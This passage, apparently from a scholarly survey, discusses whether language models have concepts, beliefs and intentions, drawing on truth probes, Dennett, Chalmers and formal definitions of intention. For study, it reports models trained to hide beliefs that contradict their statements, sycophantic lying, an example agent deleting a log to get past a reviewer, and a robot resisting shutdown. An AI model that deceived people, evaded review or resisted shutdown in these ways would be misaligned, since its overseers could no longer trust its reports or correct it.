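Four grandmasters then tried a set of puzzles based on these concepts without help. Next, they saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, with no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the last set than in the first, though some improved much more than others.

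The study had four players, a few puzzles for each concept and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from guessing what sort of move the researchers wanted. A grandmaster who noticed that the surprising move was usually right would do better without learning the concept. The experiment with the weaker network is more reassuring, because it shows that the examples have something in common that a learner can pick up and apply elsewhere.

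If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them by seeing cases, which is how Cappelen and Dever hoped people might acquire a missing predicate. In that case, the concepts weren't permanently alien. Chess is also an unusually easy test, since AlphaZero and the players share the board, the rules and the aim of winning, and its concepts classify positions and plans that people could already talk about. The result shows that people may be able to learn content that nobody has a word for, but we can't infer from it how well they would learn something like the strange maps.

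### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that existing words have human meanings that may not fit what a model represents, so explanations in those words will mislead. They recommend coining new words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. A useful word has to leave out enough detail to apply in many situations but keep enough to be informative.

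Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. The model's other weights stay the same, so the new word can only draw on abilities the model already has. In one demonstration, a new word let the user control the length of the model's answers. In another, a new word made repeated answers to the same prompt more varied. People already have words for length and variety, which made the results easy to check. The results are therefore evidence that the method works, but not that it can capture a concept nobody has a word for.

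In a follow-up later that year, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt and colleagues asked models what the new words meant. They then tested each explanation by giving it to the model in place of the new word and measuring whether the model's behaviour changed in the same way. This is a stricter test than predicting when a feature will be active, because the explanation has to reproduce the word's effect on behaviour.

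Some explanations passed although they made no sense to a human reader. They used what Hewitt and colleagues call "machine-only synonyms", ordinary English words that seem unrelated to the concept but have the same effect on the model. A person would have understood each word but been wrong about what it meant to the model. This is a small, real example of what Cappelen and Dever feared from language models, the use of familiar words with unfamiliar contents.

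## From representing something to believing or wanting it

Suppose researchers find that a model's features for *kill* and *humans* are both active. The same features would be active whether the model was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) uses this example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* to argue that researchers have to find out how a model's concepts combine into propositions, as well as which concepts it has.

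Even when a network represents a whole proposition, it could have any of several attitudes toward it. The route-planning assistant, for instance, could believe that the bridge was closed, suppose it for a story, or want to bring it about.

Researchers have made some progress on how concepts combine. Chalmers describes work from 2024 by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names in a model's activations and another to find countries. When a text says that Greg lives in Italy, the activations for "Greg" and "Italy" share values in a particular subspace, so a third probe can match each person to the right country. Attitudes are harder to identify, because a researcher would first have to know what makes a state a belief rather than a desire. Philosophers have mostly started with the creature, asking which facts about it determine what it believes and wants.

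### Lewis's problem about Karl

In 1974 David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including the state of his brain, but nothing about his mind. The task is to work out from those facts what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Donald Davidson had named this task *radical interpretation* a year earlier, but his interpreter knows only what the speaker says and does, and in what circumstances. Davidson thought this evidence was enough. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes his view that whatever a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn.

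Both versions require working out beliefs and desires together, because the same action can fit different combinations of them. If Karl takes an umbrella when he goes out, he may believe that it will rain and want to stay dry, or he may believe that umbrellas bring on rain and want to get wet. Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definitions explain each attitude in terms of the other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true.

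Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that any behaviour makes sense if the subject's beliefs and preferences are strange enough, so an interpreter needs some standard for what the subject ought to think and do. Davidson and Lewis both relied on a *principle of charity*. Davidson's interpreter assumes that the subject's beliefs are mostly true, at least about obvious matters such as whether it is raining. Lewis's assumes that the subject believes what we would have believed with the same evidence and training, including any mistakes we would have made.

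Lewis's and Davidson's versions of the principle of charity differ for a model whose training text kept repeating a myth, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Lewis's version leads us to expect the model to believe the myth, while under Davidson's the false belief counts slightly against any interpretation that includes it. Neither version guarantees that only one interpretation is best.

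### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. To predict a chess computer's moves, one can apply the laws of physics to its circuits (the physical stance), assume that it works as designed (the design stance), or assume that it wants to win, knows the position and will choose sensible moves (the *intentional stance*). Only the third is practical for somebody playing against it. According to Dennett, any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

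Successful prediction alone is too weak a test for belief, because one can predict everything a lectern does by assuming that it wants to stay where it is. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, Dennett also requires that treating the system as a believer explain its behavior better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact. The lectern fails this test, and the adding network probably does too, since "it is trying to add" predicts its outputs no better than "it adds".

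Critics took Dennett to be saying that beliefs are useful fictions. In "Real Patterns" (1991) he answered with a picture of 900 dots that form alternating black and white blocks, except that a faulty process has flipped some of the dots. Sending the picture to someone dot by dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to describe the blocks, which takes very little, and then specify the exceptions. If q is the proportion of flipped dots, the exceptions take about

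900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] bits

This comes to 73 bits when 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, 422 bits at 10 per cent and 730 bits at 25 per cent. At 50 per cent it is 900 bits, so mentioning the blocks saves nothing and the picture contains no pattern. For Dennett, a pattern is real if a description that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if the description needs many corrections.

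Dennett thought beliefs were patterns of this kind in behaviour. Someone who predicts the chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win will get some wrong, but the assumption takes only a few words to state, while a full account of the program would take millions. The shorter description is possible whether or not anyone notices it, so the pattern doesn't exist only in the observer's mind. The pattern also doesn't require the computer to contain a separate state for each belief, and on this point Dennett disagreed with philosophers who think that beliefs are internal representations.

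### Chalmers's thought log

Lewis did not expect anyone to carry out his task, because nobody could know that much about Karl. But researchers know nearly that much about a neural network, including its weights, its activations on any input and what it would do if they changed something. Chalmers's version of the problem, which he calls *propositional interpretability*, is to work out a system's attitudes from these computational facts and relevant facts about its surroundings.

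The main goal Chalmers sets is a *thought log*, a record of a model's attitudes over time that a second system would produce. In his simple chess example, the log starts with the goal of winning the game, followed by a judgement that moving the queen to f8 will win, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8. The log then lists the goal of making that move and the move itself. A list of the same propositions without the attitudes would not explain the move, because "I win this game" could be a prediction rather than a goal.

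No log could list all of a system's attitudes. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or pigs can fly, and any other claim could replace the one about pigs. Chalmers suggests, as one option, logging only *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at the time and which a network would hold in its activations. The log would then leave out *dispositional* attitudes, which a network would store in its weights. A sleeping person's belief about Paris is dispositional. Chalmers would also like logs to include a system's reasons for an attitude and the mechanism responsible for it.

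Chalmers introduces *generalised* attitudes to avoid the dispute over whether a system without a mind can believe or want anything. These attitudes explain some of what beliefs and desires explain, but they don't require a mind. A thermostat, for example, plausibly represents that the room is at 60 degrees Fahrenheit and aims to bring it to 70. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues more boldly that a language model has a real mental state if it meets a well-defined functional condition for belief, although this state is "lean" and may lack much of what goes with belief in people.

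*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that any beliefs language models had would be about which tokens go together, because developers train them from start to finish to predict tokens. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) object that this sort of argument confuses what training rewards with how a system earns the reward. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and they came to track the truth about many things because it helped them do so. A model might likewise track the truth because it helps predict text. Experiments would have to show whether models do track the truth.

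### What existing methods would leave out

Chalmers examined several current methods to see how close they come to producing a thought log. A probe can detect a proposition, as the Othello probes detected that a particular square held a black disc. But researchers have to choose the proposition in advance and know when it is true, which is easy for a board game and much harder for most of what a model might believe. Probes also suit belief-like states better than goals, because it isn't obvious how to train a probe to detect goals without already knowing what the model's goals are.

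Sparse autoencoders could record something nobody expected, but they mostly find concepts. Chalmers thinks it impossible for every proposition to have its own feature. Some features may not even be concepts. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that is active when the model flatters people, but a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery. It was also unclear from published work whether autoencoders separate goals from beliefs.

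A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, already consists of sentences, which often state goals and probabilities. But it may misreport or omit what led to the answer. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options that differed in several graded attributes. The choices were systematic enough to predict, but the attribute a model said had mattered most matched the one that drove its choices only part of the time. Reading the chain of thought is also not possible for systems that don't reason in this way.

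Natural language autoencoders, which appeared after Chalmers's paper, come closer to an open-ended log, but they don't independently check whether a state they describe as a belief is actually a belief.

### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein offer such a check. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can look inside it, though, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal mark of truth or falsity that the model attaches to a sentence and uses in producing its output. They judge a candidate for this mark by four standards.

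A representation has *accuracy* if a probe's readings of it are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer. This is a version of the principle of charity. Requiring reasonable beliefs instead would be closer to Lewis, but truth is easier to check and does more to explain why a model succeeds. A representation has *coherence* if the readings roughly obey logic and survive rewording. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France", it should give about 0.1 to "Paris is not in France", and no more than 0.9 to "Paris is in France and Proust was French".

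A representation has *uniformity* if the same way of decoding it works across subjects such as cities, numbers and people. The model also has to *use* the representation as a belief. In one illustration, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then picks the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation.

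A representation can meet each standard to some degree, and no standard is enough alone. A state that marked sentences as "true and easy to verify online" would look accurate on any practical test, since researchers can only include questions with settled answers. A state that marked what most Westerners believe could be fairly coherent. Use is hard to test because people don't know how the model uses its beliefs. Like an honest model, one that wanted to deceive someone would do better with true beliefs, but its answers would look very different.

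### A truth probe and the word "not"

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and the probes did well. Their data contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had received some training on other negated sentences. What the probes had found therefore did not meet the standard of coherence.

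Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found a likely reason in 2024. As *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) summarises their result, truth occupies two dimensions of activation space instead of one, because the model's representation of truth also depends on whether the sentence is negated. Let τ be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. After subtracting the average activation for sentences of that type, what remains is roughly

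a = τ t_G + τ p t_P

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. A probe that has seen only plain sentences will tend to learn the sum t_G + t_P. The activation for a true negated sentence is t_G − t_P, so if the two directions are at right angles, the probe gives it a score of

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_G has length 1 and t_P has length 2, a true plain sentence scores 5 and a true negated sentence scores −3, so the probe wrongly classifies the negated sentence as false. If the lengths are swapped, the negated sentence scores 3 and the probe correctly classifies it as true.

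*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) observed both outcomes in different layers. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Probes trained on plain facts were nearly perfect on other plain facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, their AUC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, so they scored the false sentence higher in almost every pair. In the middle layers they worked on negated facts too, as one would expect if t_P becomes shorter relative to t_G there. Someone who tested an early layer only on plain facts would have thought the probe had found the model's beliefs.

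### How well newer probes meet the standards

Training on both plain and negated sentences allows a probe to find t_G. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues' probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B separated clear truths from clear lies with 94 per cent accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether the wording of sentences could explain earlier results of this kind. A classifier trained only on the words of plain and negated statements about cities scored 0.50, no better than guessing, on negated statements about Spanish–English translations, while the published probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of Llama-2.

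Such a direction can also keep working after further training. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one on the model Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions, where its median AUC was 0.96. But at a threshold where only 1 per cent of false statements passed as true, the probe correctly classified only half of the true ones. A probe can therefore be good evidence that a model distinguishes truth from falsehood even if it is unreliable on individual statements.

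The results for uniformity are more mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether probes trained on one type of truth would work on others, including definitions, facts about fictional worlds and ethical claims. They mostly did, but they failed on some kinds of lying, including sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. So some directions cover many subjects and others cover only some, and a probe with narrow training may find one of the narrower directions.

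The results also depend on the type of probe. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe on the model DeepSeek-R1 reached 32 per cent accuracy on a multiple-choice test, while a probe that could learn which parts of the text to attend to reached 88 per cent. The second type of probe reached only 28 per cent when trained on random labels, so it was probably not learning the task by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein anticipated such cases by measuring uniformity relative to the available methods. A representation that looks disorderly with a simple probe may therefore turn out to be uniform with a better one.

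Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence that they meet the use standard. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some undemanding accounts of belief.

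Researchers have also looked for degrees of belief. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5, and so does someone who thinks the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, but after seeing one head they will disagree about the next toss. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave language models long sequences from 40 processes with hidden causes. Linear probes recovered the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those causes. In the cases where theory predicted it, they recovered them better than would be possible from the model's next-token predictions alone. This is good evidence for something like credence, but a probe alone doesn't show that the model uses these probabilities.

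These tests are easiest when the model and the researchers agree about the facts. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and checked those beliefs against the models' written reasoning. Activation-based detectors, which had worked on models told to lie, did much worse on these models. A judge that read the chain of thought still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

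### Whether representations are enough

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that even if a future probe met all four standards, it might have found something other than belief. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. During the trial, she reasons from that assumption, keeps her other claims consistent with it and acts on it. The difference shows only when the situation changes, because acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief is supposed to depend on evidence. To tell acceptance from belief in a model, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see which changes its behaviour. Friedman and Duede therefore think that interpretability should start from behaviour across many contexts and use internal methods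 to support it.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but that belief and desire also require stable dispositions to act. The main difficulty is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. For example, a chatbot that argues for a tax in one conversation and against it in the next has shown no preference about the tax. Goldstein and Levinstein think the way models play games suggests real plans, but that the evidence leaves the question open.

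Chalmers doubts that instability rules out belief altogether. When people give inconsistent answers on a subject, we say they have no settled view on it. A model could likewise have a stable belief about the capital of France but none about the tax.

Dispositions are easier to find in *language agents*, programs that give a language model a memory, a way to plan and an environment to act in. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simulated town from 2023 in which each agent kept a file of observations, goals and plans in English. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and changed its plans to suit them. Without the goal, it would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that most leading theories would credit such an agent with beliefs and desires.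 However, the best candidates for those beliefs and desires are sentences in a file, so the example doesn't show that the network inside the agent has any of its own.

### Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument

In 1990 William Ramsey, who later raised the job description challenge, argued with Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon that a network might have no separate beliefs. Everyday psychology assumes that people can gain or lose one belief while keeping the rest, and that one belief can cause an action while another plays no part. In their example, Alice believes that she can send e-mail from her office and that she can talk to her research assistant there. She wants to do both, but she might go only because of the belief about e-mail.

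Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a small network to say whether each of 16 sentences, such as "dogs have fur", was true. It had four hidden units, and each weight helped to produce the answers to many sentences, so no sentence was stored in its own part of the network. They then trained another network on the same sentences and one more. Its weights differed throughout, and no identifiable part corresponded to the added sentence. They concluded that if human memory works like this, beliefs as we ordinarily think of them don't exist. The same reasoning would apply to language models.

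This doesn't threaten Dennett's view, because a pattern in behaviour doesn't need a separate part for each belief. Someone who thinks that beliefs are internal representations has to answer it directly. One answer is that information spread across many units can still be separable, by direction in activation space. The adding network's frequencies overlap in this way, yet Nanda and colleagues could delete one and leave the others. But Ramsey, Stich and Garon had already objected to treating activations as beliefs, because activations come and go, while a belief lasts even when the person who holds it isn't thinking about it. In Chalmers's terms, separable directions could give a network occurrent judgements without giving it separable stored beliefs.

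Experiments that edit a model's weights are more relevant to stored beliefs. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues found a middle layer that was important for a model's answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and edited it so that the answer became Rome. The edited model also produced related answers, such as that people should fly to Rome to see the tower. This looks like replacing a belief, along with some of its expected consequences. But the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", as a person who thought the tower was in Rome could have. The edit shows that some stored associations can be changed separately, but they seem to be narrower than beliefs.

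### What belief talk leaves out

Some interpretability researchers make the more practical complaint that describing a model by its beliefs discards differences that matter for predicting its behavior. Suppose two models both answer yes when asked whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or Madrid. The first stores only the fact that the tower is in Paris and infers the answer from that. The second also stores "Paris or Madrid" as a separate item. Their lists of beliefs would be the same. But if researchers changed the stored fact from Paris to Rome, the first model would stop answering yes, while the second might continue. Researchers could predict this difference from the models' mechanisms, but not from their beliefs alone.

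Chalmers accepts that an account of a system's algorithm will often predict its behavior better than an account of its attitudes. He defends attitudes as one useful kind of explanation among several, because people can understand them, they give reasons for what a system does, and they apply to systems that work differently inside. Someone can predict what either model will tell a tourist by knowing only the belief the two models share. Chalmers also suggests recording mechanisms in the thought log, which would capture the difference between the models but make the log longer and harder to read.

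How much detail a description can leave out depends on its purpose. With Dennett's 900 dots, a person who only wants to know where the blocks are can ignore the flipped dots, but a person who has to repair the printer needs to know about them. A short list of beliefs may be enough to describe a model that people use under the conditions in which they tested it. But editing the model or putting it in an unfamiliar situation can expose differences in how it stores and uses those beliefs, and researchers then need to know the mechanism as well.

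## What an intention is and how to test for one

Someone can want a bridge to close and believe that a false report would close it, without intending to file one. People have many desires they never act on, including some they could easily satisfy. The philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Michael Bratman gave the best-known accounts of what an intention adds to a belief and a desire.

### Prediction, desire and side effects

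Early in *Intention* (1957), Anscombe contrasts two statements about the speaker's own future, "I am going to be sick" and "I am going to take a walk". The first is usually a prediction, which the speaker can support with evidence such as nausea, while the second expresses an intention, which they can support with a reason for walking. For Anscombe, an action is intentional if we can ask "why?" about it in the sense that calls for the person's reason. Someone who didn't know they were standing on a hosepipe has no answer to give, so they weren't standing on it intentionally.

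In another of her examples, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective records the margarine as butter, the mistake is in the notes. A language model that predicts the next line of a spy novel is in the detective's position. If it represents that the spy will file a false report and she doesn't, its prediction was wrong. If the model instead intended that she file a false report and she didn't, it would have failed to do what it intended.

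Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) distinguishes intentions from desires. A person can want to spend Saturday at the beach and also want to spend it painting the kitchen. Once they decide on the beach, they don't reconsider without a new reason, they look up the trains, and they turn down an invitation to lunch in town. An intention persists and constrains what else the person can sensibly plan.

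Bratman also used this to distinguish what people intend from what they merely foresee. Two bomber pilots each expect their bombs to kill the children in a school. One is attacking a munitions factory next door, while the other wants the children dead to terrorise the enemy. Suppose both are thinking of moving some troops first, and learn that this would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Only the second pilot now has a reason to leave the troops where they are. A formal test can use this difference in how the pilots would react if circumstances changed.

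### A counterfactual definition

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts. In the simplest form of the definition, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action also been certain to produce the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

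The full definition compares policies, which are rules for what to do given what the agent observes. A *setting* fixes everything that is left to chance. Suppose the agent follows policy π and could have followed π′. Let Y be a set of outcomes and W a set of settings. The main condition is

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y held in the settings W at the values π would give it)

where EU is the agent's expected utility, the average value of the results weighted by their probabilities. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if the outcome belongs to such a Y, the setting belongs to W, and no smaller choice of Y or W would satisfy the condition. Without the last requirement, we could add Alice's car to Y alongside the insurance money, and Bob would count as intending both.

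### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent has to get a report past a reviewer. Action A gets it accepted with probability 0.9, costs 0.1 and deletes a log. Action B gets it accepted with probability 0.6 at no cost and leaves the log alone. If acceptance is worth 1 and the agent doesn't care about the log, the expected utilities are

A: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8

B: 0.6 × 1 − 0 = 0.6

so the agent chooses A. To find out what it intended, we give B each of A's effects in turn and see whether A is still better.

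| What we change about B | Score of A | Score of B | Is A still better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| B is certain to get the report accepted | 0.8 | 1.0 | No |
| B gets it accepted whenever A would have | 0.8 | 0.9 | No |
| B also deletes the log | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |

The agent therefore intended to get the report accepted and did not intend to delete the log. The second row uses the simple version of the definition. The third uses the full version, which holds acceptance at the value it would have had under A, so B scores 0.9 instead of 1. The conclusion is the same under both versions, and a tie at 0.8 would have been enough to reach it.

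The full version can also be applied to each setting separately. Suppose there are ten equally likely reviewers. A would satisfy nine of them, and B would satisfy six of those nine. An agent that chooses A then intentionally causes acceptance only with the three reviewers whom A satisfies and B doesn't, because B would have worked as well with the other six. If the only alternative were to do nothing, the agent would intentionally cause acceptance with all nine. The answer therefore depends partly on which alternatives we compare the action with.

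Small changes to the story can also make the deletion intentional. Suppose the log records an error, and B succeeds less often only because some reviewers read the log. If B also deleted the log, it would get the report accepted 90 per cent of the time and score 0.9, so the agent deleted the log intentionally, as a means to acceptance. Ward and colleagues count it as an advantage that their definition covers instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else. For example, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can finish fetching coffee intends to stay on.

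Or suppose the deletion has nothing to do with acceptance, but the agent values it at 0.3 for its own sake. A now scores 1.1. Adding either effect alone to B raises its score only to 0.9, but adding both raises it to 1.2, so the agent intended both. If the deletion were worth only 0.05, A would score 0.85, and B with acceptance alone would beat it at 0.9. The agent would then value the deletion without having intended it.

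### What the test assumes

The agent does the same thing in all these versions, so nobody could tell them apart by watching it once. The test requires information about what the agent wants and what it believes its actions will cause. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him in that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, if the agent doesn't know that action A deletes the log, it can't have intended the deletion.

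The test also assumes that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. It measures only part of what Bratman described, because an agent that worked out its best action afresh at every moment could pass without ever settling on a plan. Ward and colleagues say they capture commitment by applying the definition to a whole policy, which includes future decisions. But an agent can follow a policy while constantly reconsidering it, so we would still have to check whether it sticks to its plan when a slightly better option turns up.

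The definition revises one from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The earlier definition first uses a very similar comparison to identify which variables an agent intends to affect. It then counts the agent as intending those variables to take the best values it considers possible. Both definitions give the same answer for the report, but they disagree when luck could bring about the best result. For example, a recommendation algorithm might earn a reward when a user keeps watching, and the largest reward when the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't influence. Under the older definition, the algorithm intends only that the user fall asleep, while under the newer one it intends only the watching that it brings about.

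Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also noticed that people say "hopes" rather than "intends" when success is unlikely. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win but doesn't exactly intend to. The newer definition allows an intended outcome to have any probability above zero, so it doesn't distinguish hoping from intending in such cases.

Both definitions depend on how someone has divided the world into variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that an agent diverts onto a loop, where hitting one man will stop it before it kills five others. If "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, the agent intended the first and not the second. If one variable covers both, the agent intended his death. They suggest using a single variable if the agent can't imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him. With a neural network, researchers would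 have to find out which distinctions the network itself makes.

### Testing intention from behaviour

Nobody can look up an AI system's beliefs and goals, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. Researchers fix an outcome in the agent's environment, and if the agent then changes what it does, it intended that outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that acts optimally under every such change to its environment and switches policy only for a strictly higher utility.

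One example comes from agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one of these agents, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places went for the coin wherever it was.

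They also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When instructed to make the user say "banana", it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already said "banana" but continued when the user said "apple". We would expect this pattern if GPT-4 intended to get the user to say "banana".

The test gave the wrong result in another case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Its behaviour changed once the outcome was supposedly guaranteed, so by the test it had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

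Either way, the added sentence both fixed an outcome and gave the model information that could change its beliefs or priorities. Harding's tests for representation face the same problem, because they work only if an edit leaves other properties unchanged. Researchers who put an agent in a simulated environment can avoid some of this by changing the facts instead of describing them, for instance by deleting the log beforehand. But the agent still has to find out that the log is gone, and that could make it suspicious.

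The behavioural version is also very permissive. A thermostat leaves the heating off if something else keeps the room at 20 degrees, so by this test it intends to warm the room. The adding network fails because it would compute the sum even if something else were certain to produce the right answer. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and think it fits a system better the more that system behaves like a rational agent. They argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough for the test to apply approximately, but leave open how far language models meet its assumptions.

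### Whether words need intentions behind them

A different dispute concerns the intentions behind speech. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue as follows:

1. A sentence that someone produces has a literal meaning only if they have certain intentions.
2. Language models can't plausibly have intentions of the right kind.
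3. So the sentences that language models produce have no literal meaning.

They support the first premise with examples of ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It's a baseball bat, as everyone else can see. Most people would say that Sita said something false, even though her sentence would be true if "bat" meant a baseball bat, so her intention seems to determine what the word meant. Pronouns and words such as "tall" work similarly. "Tall" may mean tall for a five-year-old or tall for a person in general.

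The argument then extends to every word, because any string of sounds or letters could mean indefinitely many things in different possible languages. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a speaker's intentions help determine which language's conventions apply. In Britain, for example, "in the boot" can mean in the back of a car, while in Canada it means in a piece of footwear.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reject the first premise, or at least weaken it. Like Cappelen and Dever, they are externalists who build on Kripke's account of names. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that the mathematician Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so what she says about Peano is false. But the history of the name is enough for her to refer to him, even though her only belief about him is mistaken. Models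 learn from text in which words already have such histories, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for a model's words to refer too.

They add that if reference does require an intention, it must be "pretty lightweight". Many speakers couldn't put it into words, and it may be only an intention to be part of a linguistic community. They see no clear argument either way on whether language models can have such an intention.

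Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that Lucy's ignorance doesn't matter but deny that this makes intentions unnecessary. Kripke's own account includes an intention to use the name as others do, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. A general intention to belong to a community also couldn't determine which kind of bat Sita meant.

This second reply supports only a weaker claim than the first premise. Sita's intention matters because her words and the situation leave two readings open. In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal and can fly. They say there is no fact about what "bat" means in this answer, and that readers choose the animal because it makes the answer relevant and informative. But if the history of the words can give "mammal" its meaning, the rest of the sentence seems enough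 to settle which meaning "bat" has. Their broader argument about all possible languages is less convincing for a model whose training text was written in known languages.

In the remaining cases, nothing in the text settles what a word refers to, as when a pronoun could refer to either of two women. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* suggests that communicative intentions may be one of several ways words get their meaning. It cites a proposal by Michaelson and Nowak that a single use of "that" can have more than one meaning, for example when a speaker points at one thing while intending another. On this view, a model's "that" might have any meanings that don't depend on intentions, but not the one that does.

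### Whether models lack the intentions

Even small children can talk without thinking "I intend to communicate that a bat is stuck", so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only *implicit* intentions. The second premise would be easy to accept if they required explicit thoughts like that one. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. She intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing her animal concept explains why she spoke.

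They give several reasons why models don't have even these. A model's tokens often don't match units of meaning. The token for "bat" has the same list of numbers whether the writer meant the animal or the club. The same kind of network can also learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so nothing in the architecture marks its inputs as language.

These reasons apply mainly to a model's input and its general design. In later layers, the activations at a word also depend on the words before it, so "bat" after a passage about caves and "bat" after a passage about cricket can produce quite different states. The same architecture could have learned about proteins, but a text model's weights result from training on text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own standard is also fairly low. It requires that an internal state with the right content explain the output, and researchers can test such explanations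 by swapping one state for another, as they did with the spider and the ant.

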